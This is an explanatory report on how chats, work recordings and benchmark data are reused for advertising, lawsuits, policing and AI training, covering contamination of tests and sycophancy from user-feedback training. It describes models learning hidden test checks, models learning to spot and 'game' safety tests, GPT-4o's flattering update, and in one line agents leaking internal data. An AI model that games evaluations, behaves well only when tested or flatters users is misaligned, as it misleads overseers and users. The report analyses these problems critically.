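European law supports the distinction. When Anthropic handles chats for a commercial customer, it acts as a "data processor", using personal data on the customer's behalf. The customer is the "controller", which decides what the data is for. A processor that trained its own models on the data would be making a decision that belongs to the customer. For consumer chats, Anthropic is the controller.

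Business customers also spend enough that an AI company wants to keep them, while losing a consumer costs it one subscription at most.

OpenAI has applied the exclusion for business data to its API since March 2023, and neither of the changes described here ended it. But this record covers less than four years, during which developers could use consumer chats instead. It is uncertain whether the exclusion would last if business data became much more valuable for training than consumer data. The market in records from companies that have shut down suggests that developers already want business data.

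The exclusion also has gaps, including one for feedback. If an employee clicks thumbs-down in a work account, Anthropic may train on the conversation, according to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can disable the feedback buttons for the whole organisation.

A lawsuit can also affect business data that a company stores. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats, including deleted ones, because of a lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers. Loizos noted that the order also applied to ChatGPT Team, a plan for small businesses, but not to Enterprise customers or those with zero data retention.

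A more common problem is probably that people use personal accounts for work. GitHub excludes enterprise customers' repositories as well as their accounts from training, which covers some of these cases, but an employer's code may be stored elsewhere. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* therefore restricts staff to Copilot licences that the university manages. They may use a personal plan with university code only if they have turned off training and obtained prior written approval.

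The contract protects the employer, but the employer can still contribute its workers' data, as Microsoft did for Copilot. GitHub planned to add its own employees' data next.

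## Reported uses of conversations and work records for advertising, profiling and investigations

Besides training AI on conversations, Meta and OpenAI use them to choose advertisements. A US court has also ordered OpenAI to give millions of conversations to its opponents in a lawsuit. Meta has recorded its employees' keystrokes and clicks to train AI, and has promised not to use the recordings in performance reviews.

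### Advertising based on Meta AI chats

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. In its October 2025 announcement, Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. The change covers voice as well as text but excludes users in the UK, the EU and South Korea, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of people who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Users elsewhere can adjust their advertising preferences, but Meta did not announce a setting to exclude their chats entirely.

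Meta said it would not use conversations about sensitive topics, such as health, sexual orientation and political views, for advertising. It is unclear how Meta will identify these conversations. A question about hotels near a fertility clinic, for example, concerns both travel and health.

Meta announced the change, as Anthropic did with its new terms, but the change adds a new kind of information to profiles Meta has built over many years. For example, Meta may know from a "like" that someone enjoys running, and might learn from a chat that they took it up after a divorce.

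### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for US adults on the Free plan and the low-priced Go plan. By August it had added the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In October it introduced a visual ad format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. By then ChatGPT was reaching 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

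OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes how the company's software chooses an advertisement. Suppose Ana asks for a cheap dinner recipe:

1. A grocery company has already submitted an advertisement, with "context hints" about the conversations it would suit.
2. The software compares Ana's chat with these hints and with the advertisement's text and web page. It may also consider her language and general location.
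3. If ad personalisation is on, the software can also use her past chats, her memories, and the advertisements she has clicked or hidden.
4. It ranks the eligible advertisements by factors that include relevance and the advertisers' bids, then shows one below the answer with a label.

The grocery company learns how many people saw or clicked its advertisement. OpenAI says advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories or name, and that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT shows no advertisements in temporary chats.

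According to OpenAI's help page, users can turn personalisation off, which suggests that it is on by default, though OpenAI does not state the default there. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before personalising their advertisements. Pogorelec does not name a country but may be describing Europe, because OpenAI did not at first offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. An opt-in there would be consistent with the GDPR's compatibility test.

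Advertisers on ChatGPT can target specific people as well as topics. The news site 404 Media tested the system by buying two advertisements, which warned users that OpenAI pays people to read chats. Cox (2026) explained in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that an advertiser can upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, and OpenAI checks which ones belong to ChatGPT users. OpenAI does not tell the advertiser which entries matched, according to *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* (Dellinger, 2026). People may have given OpenAI these details only to open an account, much as Facebook and Twitter users gave phone numbers for security.

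In February OpenAI had promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". One such guardrail is that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them with ads. Advertisers can use lists with fewer matches only to exclude people. This should stop a stalker from targeting one person, but a lender could still upload a list that matches 25,000 people who have missed payments.

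OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about health, mental health or politics, so none should appear beside Ana's question about lithium. This rule covers where advertisements appear, but OpenAI's help page does not make clear whether a memory of her illness could influence which advertisement she sees beside a recipe the following week.

In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Under OpenAI's general rule, advertisers see only the messages people send them directly. Users might therefore need to notice that they have moved from one chatbot to another before they mention, for example, their debts.

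Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* described an independent audit of who receives advertisements in ChatGPT. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts representing different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, and collected 3,602 advertisements from more than 127,000 conversations. Lower-income accounts were more likely to receive advertisements, regardless of race. The odds fell by 2% with each additional $1,000 of median household income, so a difference of $50,000 would cut them by about 64% if the effect is constant. OpenAI's software or the advertisers' own choices could produce this pattern, and a test with simulated accounts cannot show which did.

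OpenAI also uses data about its users to advertise its own products. On 30 April it told US users that it would use cookies, small files stored in a browser, to do this on other websites. Askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, a repost of a WIRED article, quotes OpenAI as saying that it does not share conversations with marketing partners.

### Anthropic's promise

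Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising. In a February 2026 post, the company said that Claude would show no sponsored links, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that it would explain why if it ever had to revisit this decision. Its Super Bowl campaign that month used the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" and cost $14 million, according to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026).

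Anthropic can therefore withdraw the promise, just as it reversed its training default in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, less than two years before ChatGPT began showing ads. If Anthropic withdrew the promise, it would already hold every chat that its users had not deleted.

### How a memory becomes a profile

Chatbot developers store notes about a user and add the notes to the text that the model processes with a new question, because the model itself does not remember users between conversations. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saved memories, which a user has asked the chatbot to keep, from reference memories, which the developer's software infers from past chats. If a note records that a user takes lithium, the chatbot can warn them about a drug interaction when they ask about painkillers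 months later.

The same note could also go into a profile of Ana. Profiling means using data about a person to infer traits or predict behaviour. A memory feature already does much of this by reducing many messages to a short list of facts about her, which advertising software can use more easily than years of raw chats. OpenAI can use the notes for this purpose without collecting anything new by giving the advertising system access to them, which it may do if both memory and ad personalisation are on.

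Users can use one setting to stop advertisements from drawing on past chats and memory while still letting the chatbot use them. But if personalisation is otherwise on, the advertising software may still use the current chat, "including personalized model responses". For example, if ChatGPT remembers that Ana has a baby and suggests a dinner they can share, its reply puts that fact into the current chat, where the advertising software could use it.

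Ana can also delete the list of topics OpenAI uses to choose advertisements for her. This does not delete her chats, so OpenAI could presumably derive similar topics from them.

Some profiling is meant to protect people. OpenAI shows no advertisements to accounts it believes belong to children. To identify those accounts, it has to estimate the ages of adults as well, using signals such as the hours when people use ChatGPT and the topics they discuss.

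### Chats as evidence in a lawsuit

In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep deleted ChatGPT chats. The *New York Times* and the other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement feared that evidence was disappearing as users deleted their chats. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats mostly ended on 26 September, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

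The next dispute was over how many chats OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after de-identification, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. The judges held that de-identification and a court order restricting access to the logs gave users enough protection. They also held that chats that reproduced no articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

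The sampled chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant material that the other possesses or controls, if the demand is proportionate to the case. A company's promises to its users do not bind its opponent, so the surest protection is never to store the data, as with API customers on zero data retention.

ChatGPT users had less say in either dispute than Spirit Airlines' flight attendants had in the sale of their records. One user asked to join the case to object to the preservation order, but Wang denied the request.

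### Police requests and company referrals

OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or an equivalent order before it gives US police the content of chats, and at least a subpoena for account details. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported the first known US warrant for information about a person who had typed particular prompts into ChatGPT. Investigators were looking for the administrator of child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts, including one about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from *Star Trek*. They asked OpenAI who had written the prompts, and OpenAI supplied some data, but the investigators appear to have identified the suspect from other clues.

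Investigators used this warrant to find out who had written a known prompt, rather than to obtain what a known suspect had written, as they ordinarily would. This is possible only if a company stores prompts with account details. A search for a rare prompt might lead to one person, but a search for a common one could expose many people who had nothing to do with the crime. *Forbes* also reported that OpenAI had received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and had provided information from 132 accounts, a tiny fraction of its users, though the count is now two years old.

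OpenAI also contacts police on its own initiative. In August 2025 it said that if its software detected a user planning to harm other people, staff would review the conversation and might report an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, it was not referring self-harm cases to police, citing users' privacy.

In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the account of the person behind a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months before the attack. Staff had discussed telling police but decided the chats did not meet the company's threshold. After the shooting OpenAI gave the Canadian police information about the account and said it would make its criteria for referrals more flexible. The case is a strong argument for using safety records to alert police. It also shows that the threshold can change after one terrible event, as happened with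 some of the contact-tracing systems. A lower threshold would probably send police more reports about people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

### Meta's recordings of its employees

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on US employees' work computers for a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work applications and websites, and took occasional screenshots. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Meta wanted to teach AI agents basic skills such as using drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company would not use the data for performance reviews or any purpose other than training. heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training* noted that he did not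 explain which sensitive content Meta would leave out.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that they could not opt out of the software on a work laptop. It could record Gmail, and he suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on that laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Employees also worried that the software would capture personal information about Meta's users. That same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. An employer deciding whom to keep could be tempted to use a detailed record of how people work, so Meta had a possible reason to break its promise from the start.

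Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on worker surveillance, though some states require employers to inform staff. Meta did not introduce the programme in Europe. In Germany, employers may log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as when they suspect a serious crime.

In early June, after weeks of protest, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Opponents still wanted the company to scrap the programme, and more than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition. Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open the data, which included private conversations. By 22 June, Meta was pausing the programme (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*).

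The programme was still suspended two months later, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. It has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any models on them.

None of these reports describes a manager using the recordings collected for AI training to judge an employee. But that is weak evidence that Meta kept its promise, because the programme ran for only about two months and employees might never learn why a manager had marked them down. The access failure is more revealing, because limiting the data to its stated purpose depends on controlling who can open it, and Meta had failed to do that. A manager could have read a colleague's messages without any change to the official purpose.

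If Meta still has the recordings, a court could also order it to produce them, for example in a lawsuit over the layoffs.

### Confirmed, permitted and feared uses

| Data | Confirmed use | Permitted or not clearly ruled out | Feared use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI chats | Choosing posts and advertisements | Using chats that only touch on a sensitive topic | Exploiting users' illnesses or money problems |
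| ChatGPT chats and memories | Choosing advertisements; estimating age | Letting a remembered illness influence an advertisement in another chat | Answers that secretly favour advertisers |
| Stored ChatGPT logs | Evidence in the copyright case; police requests and referrals | Production in other lawsuits or under other valid warrants | Routine searches for people by what they typed |
| Meta employees' recordings | Collection for AI training; exposure inside the company | A return of the programme with optional participation | Performance reviews; agents that replace the employees |

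In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* warned that the advertising industry might move into chatbots next, and ChatGPT began showing advertisements 15 months later. For *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants assessed an imaginary chatbot funded by advertising. They feared that it would show casino promotions to people who had disclosed a gambling problem, and that users could not tell when a recommendation served a sponsor. They did not test whether any real chatbot causes these harms.

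Outsiders can check some of this by recording what a browser sends. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 sent information to at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the chat's web address or identifier. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors saw. Claude, which carries no advertisements, sent a page title containing a word from the prompt to the company that supplies its customer support widget. Private chat modes substantially reduced sharing with outside companies.

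Meta AI was one of the three chatbots that contacted no outside company, although Meta uses Meta AI chats for advertising. Meta owns the chatbot and the advertising business, so it can reuse chats without sending them to anyone else, and a browser test cannot detect this reuse. Outsiders also cannot see which memory led to a particular advertisement or how often a filter for sensitive topics fails. Courts can forbid a company from telling users about a police demand, so users may not know who has read their chats.

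## Evaluation data that ends up in training

Training a model on test questions spoils the test, because the model's answer to a question it has already seen no longer shows what it can work out for itself. Reusing a chat doesn't undo its original use in this way, since a user who asked about a lease still has the answer if a company later trains on the chat. The presence of test material in training data is called contamination, and it can inflate a model's score. Contamination can happen by accident, and outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so researchers mostly look for signs of it in models' output.

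### How test questions reach a training set

To test a model that runs on a developer's servers, researchers have to send it the questions, and the developer can log them like any other prompt. In early 2024 Simone Balloccu and colleagues at Charles University reviewed 255 papers that had evaluated OpenAI's models. They estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 standard tests, or benchmarks, in a year. The researchers had entered the items through the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on them. It is not known whether OpenAI did. Items sent through OpenAI's API are less likely to be used in training, because the company excludes API data by default.

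Developers also scrape tests from the web into their training data. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real bugs in open-source software, and both the bugs and the programmers' fixes are public on GitHub. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word for some tasks. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have hinted at them, though OpenAI used another model to check for this. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

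One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it can be to distinguish contamination from knowledge. A hidden check required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2 inferred the requirement from memory of the release notes for Django, the software it was repairing. A good programmer might also know those notes, but the score was supposed to measure repair work rather than recall.

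Reinforcement learning can also turn tests into training material. A test for AI agents consists of a task, some files and a program that checks the result, and a developer can use the same package as a training exercise. The model can gradually learn what the checks require without seeing them, because it receives a reward each time it satisfies them.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had been trained on evaluation data. One task in Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden checks set a range of notes for each of the four voices, but the instructions don't mention these ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, the model included all four ranges. While solving tasks normally, it appeared to state hidden rules on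 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

Harmony textbooks list vocal ranges, so that example could reflect general knowledge. Schaeffer and Räuker report a result that is harder to explain this way. They edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the rule. Qin and colleagues partly replicated their work. Neither study shows how the model learned the rules. It may have been trained by attempting the tasks or trained on the text of the checking programs.

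### How much a leak changes a score

Suppose a model would answer 60% of a test's questions correctly if it had seen none of them. A tenth of the questions have leaked into its training data, and it answers 95% of those correctly. Its measured score is

$$0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 95\% = 63.5\%.$$

The calculation assumes that all questions count equally, that the leaked ones are as hard as the rest, and that training on them does not change the model's other answers. Easy questions might leak more often because more people discuss them online. If, without training on the leaked questions, the model would have answered 80% of them and 60% of the whole test correctly, its measured score would be only 61.5%.

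An extra 3.5 points would lift this model above a rival that scores 62% without any leak. The increase would also be hard to notice, because chance alone typically moves a score on a 500-question test by about two points.

The 95% assumption is high. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of a leak directly, using 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half of the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half, then tested both copies on all the tasks. Across two models and two types of task, exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points. The highest accuracy was only 36%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though the training repeated each record 32 times. If a tenth of a test leaked and accuracy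 on those questions rose by 10.7 points, the overall score would rise by about one point.

Singh trained small add-ons to existing models, and leaks in a model's main training can have much larger effects. Qin and colleagues tested four base models, which have finished the first stage of training but have not yet been fine-tuned into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. One copied a question including its original typo, "examble".

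The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Coding questions leaked (HumanEval) | School maths questions leaked (GSM8K) | Science questions leaked (OpenBookQA) | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
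|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Tencent's Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it is too harsh, because a model could have answered some leaked questions correctly without the leak. In the example above, it would give the model 54%, although its true accuracy is 60%. ERNIE's adjusted score on the coding test is under 4%, surely far below its real ability. The method can also miss leaks, since a model may have trained on a question without reciting it.

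### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$.

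The prompts are test questions, but they also show developers what future voters are likely to ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They estimated how much data each developer had received from the number of contests its models had taken part in:

- OpenAI: 20.4%
- Google: 19.2%
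- 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: 29.7% combined
- 41 fully open-source models: 8.9% combined

These shares are estimates of access and do not show that anyone trained on the data. They also overlap, because each prompt goes to two models. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model, but it learns which answer won only if the site discloses the votes. In the site's March 2024 policy, its founding group, LMSYS (2024), promised to release 20% of the vote data periodically.

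Developers could get more prompts by entering more models. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Cohere, which employs many of the paper's authors, raised its share of prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three versions instead of one. The authors say they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show their model less often than others.

To find out how useful the data is, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model on training mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They then compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. The last figure is 112% higher than the first, the gain reported in the paper's abstract. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge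 test, on which the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment does not support a 112% gain on the live site. This is a fair objection to the number. Singh and colleagues had anticipated it, writing that ArenaHard rankings correlate closely with the site's, but that correlation might weaken for a model trained to do well on such prompts. The experiment still makes it plausible that Arena data helps on the live site by some unknown amount.

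LMArena also objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models' share, because the figure in LMArena's own statistics was 40.9%. Much of the difference comes from how "open" is defined, since the paper's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%. LMArena said that any developer could privately test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues had found no private entries from academic labs and suspected that only some developers knew about the option.

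Training on last month's prompts is contamination in the strict sense only if the same prompts appear again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Developers can also tune a model to voters' preferences without using leaked prompts. In 2025, for example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that LMArena, as quoted by Willison (2025), called "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

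The site has since become more explicit about this use. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed developers testing unreleased models to receive samples of up to 20% of the votes. Arena's April 2026 policy mentions no such limit and says that the site shares conversations from these tests, after software removes personal details, to help developers improve their models. The company also sells AI developers evaluations based on user feedback, a service LMArena introduced as a way for them to improve their models.

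Arena's *FAQ* tells users about the data sharing and advises them to leave out sensitive information. Because Arena discloses the sharing, this is a weak case of function creep, as with Anthropic's new terms. Still, people who think they are only judging models are helping to build them too.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that developers could not train on them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems, and the public learned the same day that OpenAI had funded the test.

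In a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor for Epoch complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems should have known about the funding and whether their work might help to improve AI systems. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in January 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

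According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and Epoch could not show them to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, which many of them did not know.

Besiroglu had also mentioned a held-out set, problems kept from OpenAI so that Epoch could check OpenAI's models independently. Epoch's clarification said this set of 50 problems was still being finalised. OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. The set was therefore unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score, as bruce pointed out at the time in *bruce's Shortform*.

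No published evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But the agreement not to train on them, at least as Epoch described it, doesn't rule out other uses. A developer could compare several versions of a model on the problems and release the best one, or write similar problems and train on those. Singh and colleagues make the same point about Arena data, which a developer could use to choose other training data.

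### When training on test data is legitimate

Developers sometimes have good reason to train on test data. Suppose a safety tester poses as someone who takes lithium and has shaking hands, and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot suggests an extra dose, which is dangerous because shaking can be a sign of too much lithium. It would be hard to defend a developer that knew about this and didn't fix the model. An obvious fix is to train on a corrected version of the conversation.

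The developer can then no longer use that conversation as an independent test. If the repaired model answers correctly, it may have learned to take symptoms of overdose seriously, or only to give a particular answer about lithium. The developer can still use the old question to check whether the fault has come back, but a correct answer is little evidence of how the model handles other medicines.

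Developers can keep their tests partly independent of training by dividing the failures they find before repairing anything, then training on one part and testing on the other. Rewording the old questions is not enough, because in Singh's LeakScale experiment the gains from exposure to test questions persisted after rewording. Safety repairs are meant to carry over to some cases outside the training examples, so the new tests need different situations, preferably written by people who have not seen those examples.

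Training on safety tests might also teach a model to recognise them and behave better only while being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had become much better at spotting tests within a few months. Chow does not link this to training on test material, but the finding gives developers who reuse test conversations a reason to check for such an effect.

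### How well the safeguards have worked

FrontierMath's held-out problems now provide some evidence about whether OpenAI kept its agreement not to train on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with scores on held-out problems, whose solutions it did not have. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the held-out problems, a difference in the direction that training on the solutions would produce. On the hardest problems, it solved only 25% of the first group and 55% of the held-out problems. Epoch considered neither difference statistically significant.

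This comparison could reveal heavy cheating but not a small advantage. The main set has only 53 problems with withheld solutions, so chance alone typically moves the score on them by about seven points. A larger held-out set would be more sensitive, but mathematicians would have to write it. Keeping a test private also means fewer people can find its mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Public tests can be flawed too. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. And a private set stays private only if its keeper's systems are secure. The release of internal data by OpenAI's agents in September 2026 showed that this can't be assumed.

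Makers of tests that are available online can add a marker string, a unique series of characters, to the test files. Developers can then filter out any page that contains the string, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. The makers of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, added a marker string and put the files behind a password, but Qin and colleagues found that ERNIE could recite 34.6% of the questions with their answers. The other three models recited none. A marker string works only if a developer looks for it and the copy still contains it. Even a developer that removes every exact copy may train on paraphrases, parts of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data based on the questions, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026).

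Some tests now regularly add new questions to avoid old leaks. But once someone sends a new question to a hosted model that logs it, that question could end up in training data too. Arena's repeated prompts also show that new questions can resemble old ones. New questions may also differ in difficulty. Qin and colleagues ran two models on 89 coding tasks and then on altered versions of the same tasks. Scores fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The models may have been overtrained on the originals, or the altered tasks may be harder. Researchers could check whether the altered tasks are harder by giving both versions to human programmers who have seen neither.

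## Experiments on training models with user feedback

Training a model on user ratings can make them a less reliable measure of its quality, much as training on test questions can make test scores less reliable. A thumbs-up is a useful sign to a company that a user liked an answer. If the company trains a model to earn more of them, the model may learn to give better answers or only to please people, and the number of thumbs-ups can rise either way.

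### From a click to a reward

The simplest method uses the user's acceptance or rejection of an output as the reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding assistant that records a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass. The assistant therefore records a rejection when a programmer spends twelve seconds checking a good suggestion, and an acceptance when a programmer presses Tab without reading.

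Written replies need interpretation before they can be used for training. The labelling rules in *WildReward* (2026) turn a user's next message into a score from 1 to 5. An enthusiastic follow-up question gets a 4. "Okay, next question" gets a 3, but the labeller may raise this to 4 if the model's answer was good or lower it to 1 if it was wrong or unsafe. An adjusted score reflects the labeller's opinion as well as the user's.

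Most users rate nothing, so developers often rely on predicted ratings from a second model, called a reward model. Suppose Ana tells the chatbot she is sure that 30 days' notice is enough, although her landlord's letter says two months. The chatbot could give either of two answers:

- **Pleasing:** "Yes, 30 days is fine, and it's smart to plan ahead."
- **Accurate:** "The letter says two months, so you may owe another month's rent."

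Before training, the chatbot gives the pleasing answer 20% of the time. The reward model predicts that 80% of people who rate the pleasing answer would click thumbs-up, but only 30% of those who rate the accurate one. The rewards are therefore 0.8 and 0.3. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of training on such rewards:

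$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is how hard the developer optimises for it. The chatbot gives the pleasing answer 40% of the time if $\beta$ is 2 and 83% if $\beta$ is 6. The rewards contain no information about which answer is true.

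Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues prove that training on people's ratings increases sycophancy only if agreeable answers tend to receive higher rewards, which the training formula weights exponentially. Training therefore amplifies a bias already in the ratings. If most people preferred the accurate answer, the same formula would make the pleasing one rarer. The effect also nearly disappears if the model almost never gave the pleasing answer before training. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

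### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI said it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

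The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback". Its account includes no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

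Before the release, the model did well on the standard tests, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Users in an A/B test seemed to like it, however, and OpenAI decided to trust the users over the testers and release it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it relied partly on ratings, the same kind of signal the company had just trained the model to improve. A good result was therefore likely whether the answers had become more useful or only more flattering. The expert testers' impressions were more independent because they were not part of the reward.

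OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. None of these measures rules out training on ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

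### Simulated users and manipulation

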